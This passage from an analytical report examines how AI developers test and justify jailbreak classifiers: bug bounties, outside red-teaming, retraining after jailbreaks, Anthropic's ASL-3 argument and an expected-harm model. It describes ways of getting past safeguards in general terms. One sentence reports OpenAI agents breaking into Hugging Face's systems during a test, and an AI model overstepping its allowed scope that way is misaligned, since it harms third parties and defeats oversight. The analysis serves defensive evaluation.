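That rate applies only to people who succeed. A tester who thinks he has a one in ten chance of winning $26,000 for 50 hours of work can expect $52 an hour, plus anything he earns for partial results. In the invited study, Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour based on the mean estimate of time spent. Some skilled people will work for curiosity or reputation, but a security consultant choosing between jobs would probably look at the average rate.

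The maximum bounty has to be competitive with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for jailbreaks on black markets and says it may raise its rewards if they sell for more there. A higher reward makes it more likely that people who look for jailbreaks to make money will report them to Anthropic, but it has no effect on those who want to use the jailbreaks themselves.

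Anthropic later changed the rewards to correct some weaknesses in its earlier tests. Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum from $25,000 to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. They also added 5% for each additional answer with at least 75% of a helpful-only model's detail, which gave participants some reason to continue past the 50% pass mark. The premium is modest, so a tester might still earn more by moving on to the next question. Participants also received practice questions with rubrics, which improved the quality of their reports.

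OpenAI selected researchers for its ChatGPT agent bounty by invitation or application. Participants had to use a single jailbreak strategy to get through a series of steps. Selecting participants lowers the risk that someone will misuse what they find, but it also reduces the number of people looking for jailbreaks.

### Later classifiers under attack

Cunningham and colleagues used bounties to compare four generations of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew out answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions at half the detail of a helpful-only model. They then divided the count by the number of queries to allow for different amounts of testing.

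| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system had the lowest vulnerability rate, at about 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the oldest system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover.

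These counts are too small to rank the newer systems confidently. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average. If discoveries are independent, they would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would be about 48%, so the production system may be no more robust than the exchange classifier. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the two newest systems, which makes comparisons with the older ones less certain. There is stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that the newer designs as a group are better than the oldest.

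No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort. A zero in the table therefore shows only that participants didn't find a universal jailbreak under the bounty's conditions. The researchers thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research organization FAR.AI for testing versions of the classifiers, but they don't say who broke the two-stage system.

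### Testing by outsiders

OpenAI gave outside testers access to the safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for GPT-5 soon afterward. The table summarizes the biological and chemical safeguard tests as OpenAI reported them.

| System | Tester | Access | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | UK AI Security Institute | Prototype safeguards, policy text and the monitors' reasoning | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks, all patched |
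| ChatGPT agent | CAISI | Prototype safeguards | Not stated | No separate result |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | Not stated | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | Prototype safeguards, monitor design, policy and the monitors' reasoning | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer |
| GPT-5 | CAISI | Early access to the model | Not stated | No separate result |
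| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | API (programming interface) | 80 hours in one week | Partial vulnerabilities and one possible full bypass with much worse answers |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan, a security company | Its own testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |

The UK institute had the best access and found the most serious problems. It could read the reasoning of the models judging its prompts, which an ordinary attacker can't do, so its success doesn't mean a member of the public would have found the same attacks. But inside knowledge can reveal weaknesses that an outsider would eventually find, which is a good reason to provide it before release.

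OpenAI had patched all seven attacks on ChatGPT agent by the time it published its results, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system. With GPT-5, OpenAI was still patching the attack that got past every layer. It argued that anyone developing that attack in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. This is reasonable if the attacker doesn't keep switching accounts, but someone who receives the finished attack may trigger far fewer flags.

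FAR.AI judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the defenses relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

OpenAI also paid for its own expert testing. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions on ChatGPT agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed. For GPT-5, 19 biologists worked a total of about 380 hours over ten days and shared their discoveries as they went. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three contained information practically useful for a weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked those.

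The company also used the ChatGPT agent tests to check its account enforcement. It sent two days of the red-teamers' traffic through the normal process, which flagged every active tester, and staff then banned them all. This result is encouraging, but the testers had little reason to hide their attacks. A patient attacker would send fewer suspicious requests and mix them with ordinary ones.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found that the expert time needed for a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, described an increase from ten minutes to seven hours over six months in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, probably for the same two models.

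Seven hours is far less than the 33 that the fastest winner of Anthropic's challenge needed. The two figures may describe different safeguards, and the institute's staff are specialists in this work. A developer claiming protection against well-funded attackers should therefore give more weight to the institute's hours than to those of bounty participants.

Davies also reported that it took five hours to unlock biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Such a large gap suggests that developers' extra work on biology has made a real difference, but that it does not automatically protect against misuse in other subjects. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so developers cannot expect safeguards to improve just because their models become more capable.

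The institute's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 fit this pattern, since it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter automated test for GPT-5.6's successor, in which an attacking model adapts over several turns. OpenAI counts the defense as successful only if it withstands all of a fixed number of attempts. A model that withstands 99% of independent attempts would have only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row.

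Astra did better on this test than earlier models, even though OpenAI had not used these attackers in training. But OpenAI ran its jailbreak evaluations without the classifiers it uses in production, so the scores are evidence about Astra's trained refusals and don't measure how much longer an attacker would need to get past the classifiers as well.

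## How the evidence becomes a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable

Skilled testers eventually got past most of the classifiers they attacked at length, and developers expect attackers to find more weaknesses. The case for release therefore has to allow for some safeguard failures. Anthropic argues that working jailbreaks will be rare, that it will notice and fix them, and that an attacker will not get enough help in the meantime.

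### Finding and repairing a jailbreak

Someone has to notice that a classifier has failed before anyone can repair it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic relied on several ways to detect failures. Its offline monitors can reveal a jailbreak in use or help estimate how often people discover new ones. To check the monitors, Anthropic also planned to run them on traffic from bounty participants. The company knows these people are attacking the classifiers, so it can count how many of them the monitors flag.

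Threat intelligence covers what happens outside Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic pays firms to watch black markets, search public forums for universal jailbreaks, and look for leaked API keys (the credentials that let software use the model), especially keys belonging to customers exempt from the classifiers.

These methods find different jailbreaks. A forum search can find a technique that someone has posted, but Anthropic will probably learn of a private one only by monitoring the exchanges of the person using it. The company's later decision to put less emphasis on offline monitoring weakens the main way of noticing private jailbreaks, though it probably matters little for public ones.

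Once Anthropic has an example of a jailbreak, it needs to block the whole technique and not just that prompt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called jailbreak proliferation. The researchers showed a language model a successful jailbreak, asked it to summarize the strategy, and had it write similar prompts for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy and used them, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a classifier that screens users' requests.

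Peng and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on six jailbreak strategies and three language models. After the developer had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the classifier had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. A variant might hide the request in Morse code where the original had used a simple letter cipher. Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests. But the researchers assumed that the developer could recognize a harmful answer after sending it, so their results show only how well retraining works once the developer knows about the jailbreak.

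Anthropic ran a similar test on about 16,000 prompts from the invited testers who had attacked its prototype. It split the prompts into an earlier and a later half, generated variations on the earlier ones, and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. If that half contained 8,000 prompts, successful attacks fell from about 880 to about 42.

Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, since a developer always has to defend against future attacks using past examples. The test probably still overstates how much retraining helps. Many of the same people presumably wrote prompts in both halves and kept using techniques they liked. They also had no chance to adapt to the retrained classifier, because they wrote their later prompts against the old one.

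The retraining that made this repair also raised false positives on GPQA's biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes it can reverse much of this increase by adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data. If it could not, and each repair raised the rate by the same amount, five repairs would bring it to about 36%. A developer that makes frequent repairs therefore has to check the false positive rate on biology questions after each one.

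Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though Anthropic said putting it into production could take days. More generally, it expected to make many adjustments to its classifiers within one to ten days. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, fixing it could require a new kind of defense and take weeks or months. How fast Anthropic acts depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the fix requires and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

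### The ASL-3 argument as premises

Anthropic's conclusion that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard can be written as five premises and a conclusion.

1. An attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and is pursuing the kinds of weapon that the classifiers cover.
2. To get those answers, he needs a highly effective universal jailbreak or some way to avoid the classifiers altogether.
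3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and few people have a reason to look for them.
4. If one becomes public, Anthropic will probably notice it and fix it quickly.
5. The attacker's other options are unlikely to succeed.
6. The safeguards therefore put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, which is how Anthropic interprets the standard.

The red-teaming results reasonably support the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find, but the claim that few people will look for them is less well supported. Anthropic reasoned that its classifiers blocked only a small number of uses, so most customers would never run into them, and those with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. This reasoning was sensible for the narrow biology classifiers of 2025. It applies less well to Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers block large parts of biology and cybersecurity, so many more people with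 harmless purposes now have a reason to look for a way around them.

Anthropic also expected its safeguards to become more robust over time, because training a classifier against one kind of jailbreak can help it resist others. The results on unseen variants in *Rapid Response* partly support this, but those variants were modified versions of known strategies. Anthropic acknowledged that some future attacks would probably get around its defenses entirely.

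Anthropic considered seven ways in which an attacker might get sustained help. Three involve a universal jailbreak, which he could find on the internet, discover himself or obtain from someone else, perhaps on a black market. He could also exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights, or use an unprotected copy that someone else had stolen and made widely available. He might also get enough help without any of these, for example by asking about seemingly harmless topics. Anthropic thought an attacker was much more likely to find a universal jailbreak on the internet than to succeed in any of the other six ways, which it judged unlikely.

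Its argument against the private jailbreak is that the attacker would have to find one well before bounty participants, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online, all searching at once. This holds if there are only a few jailbreaks, since a large crowd will usually find each one first. If there are many, the crowd could find a dozen without finding the attacker's. Fixing those might also block his, depending on how similar they are.

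Anthropic argued that a black-market jailbreak would also have to stay secret, so the seller would have to sell it only to people who would not report it for the reward. The attacker would have to be one of those buyers and accept the risk that the purchase would expose him. Anthropic thought it unlikely that all these conditions would be met together. But they are not independent, because a seller whose jailbreak stops working once Anthropic hears about it has a strong commercial reason to choose discreet buyers.

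Anthropic relies on vetting, security requirements for trusted users and continued monitoring of their use to address the risk from exemptions. It relies on the ASL-3 security controls to address theft, and on noticing and shutting down any stolen copy that became widely available. Its weakest answer concerns attackers who ask harmless-looking questions. It says the classifiers are designed to block such attempts, which is not evidence that they do. An attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts or ask another company's model some of them.

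The public report assesses each possibility separately and does not estimate the probability that at least one would work, which can be much higher than the probability for any single one. For illustration, if each of the six possibilities other than the public jailbreak had an independent 2% chance of working for a given attacker, the chance that at least one would work would be about 11% (1 − 0.98^6). Combining the risks therefore requires replacing "unlikely" with a number, or at least a range.

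### The forecast for public jailbreaks

Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", and said that a model jailbroken this way would probably give somewhat worse answers than the unprotected model. This estimate is unusually specific for a safety argument, and the company deserves credit for committing to a figure that could turn out to be wrong.

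Anthropic said that such jailbreaks would "rarely" be available, but one day in ten is about 36 days a year, and one day in five is 73. Over a 60-day project, an attacker could expect a working jailbreak to be publicly available on 6 to 12 days.

His chance of getting at least one such day depends on how the days are distributed. If each day independently has a 10% chance, his chance over 60 days is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8%. Independence is unrealistic, because a jailbreak that works on Monday will probably still work on Tuesday. If the 60 days instead form 12 independent five-day blocks, each with a 10% chance that a jailbreak is available throughout and otherwise none at all, his chance is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. If the 10% is raised to 20%, his chance is 93% with blocks and practically 100% with independent days.

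| Share of days with a public jailbreak | Expected days in 60 | Chance of at least one, independent days | Chance of at least one, five-day blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 99.8% | 72% |
| 1 in 5 | 12 | More than 99.9% | 93% |

Even if the forecast is correct, most attackers who persist for two months will have some access to a jailbroken model. The forecast supports Anthropic's conclusion only if brief or interrupted access isn't enough for these attackers, which Anthropic bases on its assumption that a novice needs persistent guidance.

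Even if one session isn't enough, interrupted access might still count as persistent guidance, because a novice who gets stuck doesn't necessarily need an answer that day. If jailbreaks had an independent one-in-ten chance of working each day, he would wait about nine days on average for the next opportunity. Getting stuck eight times would delay him by about 72 days, which is serious but wouldn't necessarily make him give up. If the working days instead came in five-day blocks, the average wait would be about six weeks, and eight such waits would take most of a year, although each block would also give him five days in a row to ask follow-up questions. Longer gaps between jailbreaks therefore help the defender a good deal, even if the total number of working days stays the same.

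The forecast also implies a limit on how often new jailbreaks can appear. If they don't overlap, the share of days with one available is the average time each remains usable divided by the average time between new ones. If each lasts five days, including the time Anthropic takes to notice it, no more than one can become public every 50 days for the share to stay at one day in ten. If each lasts ten days, the limit is one every 100 days. Retraining a classifier in 40 minutes does little to shorten those periods if noticing the jailbreak and deploying the fix take most of a week.

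Checking whether the forecast held would require the date each jailbreak became public, the date Anthropic's fix took effect, and a measure of how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. The last of these could be disputed. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that a jailbreak with relatively minor degradation might still count as highly effective, and that it is often unclear whether the degradation is minor. A scale like the one Anthropic has since drafted for cyber jailbreaks would make a public record of biology jailbreaks easier to interpret.

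The ratings that Anthropic has published since 2025 are a poor substitute for such a record. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and listed searches for widely available universal jailbreaks among the protections supporting that rating. But the rating also depends on many other things, such as how many people attempt an attack. It could be correct even if jailbreaks had been available far more often than Anthropic expected, as long as nobody dangerous had used them.

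Other published evidence has similar limits. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that implementing the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible, but feasibility doesn't show how often the safeguards failed. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows that the company catches some biological misuse and uses what it learns to strengthen its safeguards, but a list of detected cases can't show how many the company missed or how long a jailbreak was public. Universal jailbreaks found in bounties can't be counted toward that time because participants report them privately.

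If jailbreaks were available far more often than forecast, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and consider more costly measures. It did not commit to any particular measure, or say how far the frequency would have to exceed the forecast before it considered them.

### Turning evasion effort into a risk estimate

A developer can instead calculate how much risk its safeguards remove and compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build such an argument. The team includes people from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the paper is not evidence that any released model is safe.

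The developer first decides how much expected harm it will accept per year. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this step as missing from current practice, because developers test their safeguards but often cannot say what result would be good enough for release.

Experts then assemble a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each red-teamer has spent evading the safeguards and how many requests the model has fulfilled so far. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing how many hours it takes to get one request fulfilled, ten requests and so on.

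Some safeguards, such as account bans, are easier to test separately. Red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend most of their time opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead telling testers when they would have lost an account and adding a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. A developer such as OpenAI, which relies heavily on account enforcement, could then state how much delay its bans cause.

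The test also has to account for patching. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it to answer every question in an afternoon. A real attacker might benefit from only a few answers a day, and the developer might patch the jailbreak before he could use the rest. The hypothetical developer therefore patches during the test every 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled three requests, whichever comes first.

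The uplift model combines these results with estimates of how attackers behave. Its inputs are:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year to cause large-scale harm
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, where *t* is time
- *p*(*t*), the probability that someone who works for time *t* succeeds, estimated separately with no assistant and with an unprotected one
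- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker would make to an unprotected assistant
- *E*(*r*), the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, which comes from the red-teaming

The annual risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average probability of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The assistant's contribution is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

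U = R(protected) − R(none)

The paper's printed formula for R(none) uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, but the definitions make clear that it should use the curve for no assistant.

One more equation brings in the safeguards:

p(protected) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(unprotected) at time r/Q

Someone who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, he needs *E*(*r*) more days to get equally far, and his chance of success is then the same as it would have been without them. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by delaying attackers, some of whom will give up before they get that far.

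### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Half of the attackers give up after 30 days, 30% after 90 days and 20% after 180 days, so the average attempt lasts 78 days. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without an assistant, and 0.05 points with an unprotected assistant.

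With no assistant, the average attacker has a 0.78% chance of success, and the annual risk is 10 × $1 billion × 0.0078, or $78 million. With an unprotected assistant, the chance rises to 3.9% and the annual risk to $390 million. Releasing the model without safeguards would therefore add $312 million in expected damage per year.

Now suppose an attacker normally makes two requests a day, and red-teamers need an extra half day to get each one past the safeguards. A day's worth of requests now takes two days, so each day of work adds only 0.025 points. The risk falls to $195 million, and the assistant accounts for $117 million of that. If the developer's limit is $100 million, it cannot release the model yet.

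The table shows how the added risk changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Added risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | $117 million |
| Eight attempts a year instead of ten | $94 million |
| 100 attempts a year | $1.17 billion |
| Unprotected assistant adds 0.1 points a day instead of 0.05 | $312 million |
| Evading the safeguards takes a full day per request | $52 million |
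| Attackers spend 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak, then need no more time | $281 million |
| Attackers copy a finished universal jailbreak | $312 million |

If the experts expect eight attempts a year instead of ten, the developer may release the model even though its safeguards are no better. No one can measure the number of attempts that precisely. A realistic range might be one to 100, which would put the added risk between about $12 million and $1.17 billion. Anthropic cited this kind of uncertainty when it declined to state a probability of catastrophe.

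One less fragile result is the share of added risk that the safeguards remove, which is 62.5% in the starting example ($195 million of $312 million). That share does not depend on the number of attempts or the damage from each, because changing either one changes the risk in every scenario by the same proportion. A developer that cannot estimate how many attackers there are could still publish the share and explain how it measured the delay. It would need to estimate how the chance of success grows with time and how long attackers persist, but trials with volunteers can give at least some evidence about the first.

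The two rows on universal jailbreaks show that the added risk depends heavily on how many attackers have one. Winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed an average of fifty hours to find one. At eight hours a day, this delays an attacker by just over six days and removes only 10% of the added risk. But very few people can find such a jailbreak. If only 1.2% of attackers could, the same share as in the challenge, and the others got nothing from the assistant, the added risk would be about $3.4 million. Once the jailbreak is public, everyone can use it, and the added risk is over 90 times as high. Anthropic therefore seems right to treat public jailbreaks as the main threat, and measuring how long they stay public would probably be more useful than another few hundred hours of red-teaming.

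Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only through time. But an attacker may change his plan to avoid heavily blocked topics, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Fear of being reported to the police could also deter him before he has lost much time, which would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

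The developer builds some caution into the red-teaming. Testers may answer the easiest questions first, although a real attacker needs the specific answers that their project requires. Testers also learn the score of each answer and can try again. The developer hires people with proven skill, pays them well for success, replaces those who do poorly, and makes sure that no tester owns shares in the company. It also hides the test requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody can tune a classifier to them.

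Even so, much of the case rests on expert judgment about whether the test requests represent the real threat, whether other routes to harm matter, and whether the model's assumptions and inputs are cautious enough. The formula makes these judgments visible and lets others change them, which is an advantage over a statement that the risk is low, but it does not make them more accurate. The researchers call the formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that excessive caution could burden developers with false alarms.

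### When the estimate should trigger a response

The hypothetical developer in the paper continues testing after release. Red-teamers spend months looking for jailbreaks, and may search for them online or buy them on black markets, as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is heading toward the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To see whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. Attackers partway through a project kept their progress and continued at the faster pace of someone with an unprotected assistant. In this example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that responded within one month would still have two months left.

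The delay exists because attackers need time to turn better answers into harm. It would be much shorter for a cyberattack that required only one good answer. The researchers say their argument is hard to justify where a few requests could cause significant harm. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. A widely publicized jailbreak might well encourage more people to try, so a developer using this method should also run the simulation with a surge in attempts.

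This approach has a clearer trigger than Anthropic's 2025 argument. The developer has to act before its estimate passes a stated limit, and outsiders with access to the estimate can see if it breaks its own rule. But a developer under commercial pressure could keep the estimate below the limit by revising an input that nobody can check. Publishing the inputs before red-teaming begins would make this harder.

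### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind also distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and arguing that safeguards keep people from misusing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company would make the second kind of argument. The safeguards include trained refusals, classifier monitoring, access restrictions, and security for the model's weights. They also include efforts to make society less vulnerable, such as fixing flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them.

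The developer first writes down why it believes these measures are enough, then picks out the assumptions the argument depends on. One might be that its classifiers detect users seeking information about a particular step in making a biological weapon. Red-teamers try to find cases where the assumption is false. If they find any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need improving.

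Shah and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. The developer could tell them exactly how the safeguards work or set the classifiers to block less than usual. It could also use a separate team or outside testers, who are less likely to share the blind spots of the people who built the safeguards.

This method focuses more on finding the assumption that would invalidate the argument if it failed, while the uplift model focuses more on measuring what happens if the assumptions hold. A developer could easily do both, but DeepMind's approach has no equivalent of the one-day-in-ten forecast or the annual limit on expected harm. The researchers say that red-teaming can show how hard it is to get at a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. They expect early safety cases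 to depend heavily on qualitative evidence. Until that changes, the developer has to judge for itself whether a failed assumption is serious enough to stop a release.

### What would reopen the argument

An argument that was sound at release can become unsound if attackers learn, models improve or someone makes a mistake operating the safeguards. Anthropic said it would reassess its ASL-3 argument at least once a year and listed developments it would watch for in between. These include evidence of more attackers than it had assumed, public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and dangerous topics that the classifiers don't cover.

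Anthropic's 30-day rule requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to investigate such a change and take appropriate corrective action by the deadline. The officer must also consider the same list before the company releases a significantly different model, puts an existing model into a new product, or offers a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Anthropic named possible responses without committing to them. It has since adopted at least two, adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and raising its maximum bounty.

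The uplift model also gives its hypothetical developer a 30-day grace period, but that period starts when a forecast shows the risk heading toward the limit, while Anthropic's starts when the company learns that something has already changed. For a jailbreak, Anthropic would normally hope to act much sooner, within its one to ten days. But if an attacker needs 60 days and Anthropic discovers a problem it can't fix quickly, the rule allows half of the attacker's project to pass before corrective action is due.

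A classifier outage is the clearest case for reopening the argument. If the output classifiers stop working, the system can return an error or answer without them. Anthropic wrote that it would treat a period in which the system answered harmful requests without classifiers as somewhat like a period with a public universal jailbreak, but worse. This is appropriate because taking advantage of such a period requires no skill. Such days should therefore count toward the one in five to ten, and a developer that reported only jailbreaks would understate how often its model was exposed.

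Differences between products can be just as serious, and Anthropic's experience shows how long they can go unnoticed. In May 2025, it promised to keep an inventory of where its models ran and to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across products. The gap in classifier coverage on its human feedback platforms began that month. The Next Web reported around 133 million exchanges there, or roughly 2,700 per person with access, while Anthropic thinks a novice attacker would need dozens of answers.

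Most of these people were presumably doing the work they had been hired to do, and a member of the public could not simply sign up. The gap was therefore open to far fewer people than a public jailbreak would have been. It also doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven possibilities Anthropic had considered. The closest is abuse of a trusted customer's exemption, but Anthropic's argument about that possibility depends on having vetted the customers and knowing they were exempt.

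The 30-day rule could not shorten the gap, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic learns of a problem. A deadline for regularly checking that every product sends its traffic through the classifiers would have been more useful here than a deadline for responding. Such checks are also much easier than estimating how many people want to build a weapon.

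## How classifiers figured in release decisions from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI first released models under these stronger protections because they could not rule out that the models were dangerous. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it believed had reached the highest threshold in its framework, on the grounds that its safeguards made the risk acceptable. A weak classifier does little harm if the model turns out to be less capable than feared, but OpenAI could no longer count on that, so the safeguards mattered much more.

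### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The company added steps after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It has also begun to use safety cases. But it wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which allows the company to make some decisions without the group's review.

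The group did take part in the decision on Astra, basing its recommendation on an internal Safeguards Report. Leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary of the report that left out details that might help attackers. It reported the decision in one sentence, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the group disagreed.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the approval of a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust do too. Because a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's deployed models, connecting an approval to one release can be harder than at OpenAI.

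### Releases made as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, so the case for release did not rest entirely on its biology classifiers. If the company had thought, for example, that there was a 30% chance that Opus 4 could give novices significant help, there would still have been a 70% chance that it could not, even if the classifiers had failed completely. A developer that has already concluded that its model is dangerous cannot rely on the chance that the model lacks the capability.

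OpenAI faced the same question in biology soon afterward. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching the High threshold in June 2025, and it responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the following month and treated it as High, despite having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company relied on trained refusals, a two-tier monitor and account bans, but did not publish a test of all three together.

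Cybersecurity came next. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk and was setting up a Frontier Risk Council that would include experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. For GPT-5.6, for instance, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It still rated that model High rather than Critical.

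### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model with different safeguards, and has done the same with the 5.1 versions. This makes the effect of its safeguards unusually easy to see. If Fable 5 blocks a request that Mythos 5 answers, the cause is the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. For most other releases, outsiders have only the developer's own tests of the model without safeguards.

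A developer can also change a model's safeguards after release, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. An argument for the launch that relied on the broad classifier does not automatically apply to the narrow one, so a developer that loosens a classifier should make a new argument, even though it is not releasing a new model.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that Anthropic (for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) and Google (for Gemini 3.8 Flash) also keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

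A developer can also be mistaken about where its classifiers are running. Anthropic's human feedback platforms lacked its guards for 11 months, and it released several models during that time, apparently without knowing that part of the protection it relied on was missing. The higher risk rating in its August 2026 Risk Report came too late to affect those decisions.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

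On August 7, 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, it said that Astra met the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on it was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later that month.

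OpenAI's experts also ran longer trials on real software. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public release's defenses. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a separate trial, it took control of a hardened operating system from an unprivileged account within 12 hours.

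Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found severe flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

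OpenAI could probably have argued for a lower rating, because the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the published trials show success against one browser and one operating system. It deserves some credit for choosing the more cautious interpretation, since doing so obliged it to strengthen its safeguards and delay the release.

### What OpenAI specified for a Critical model

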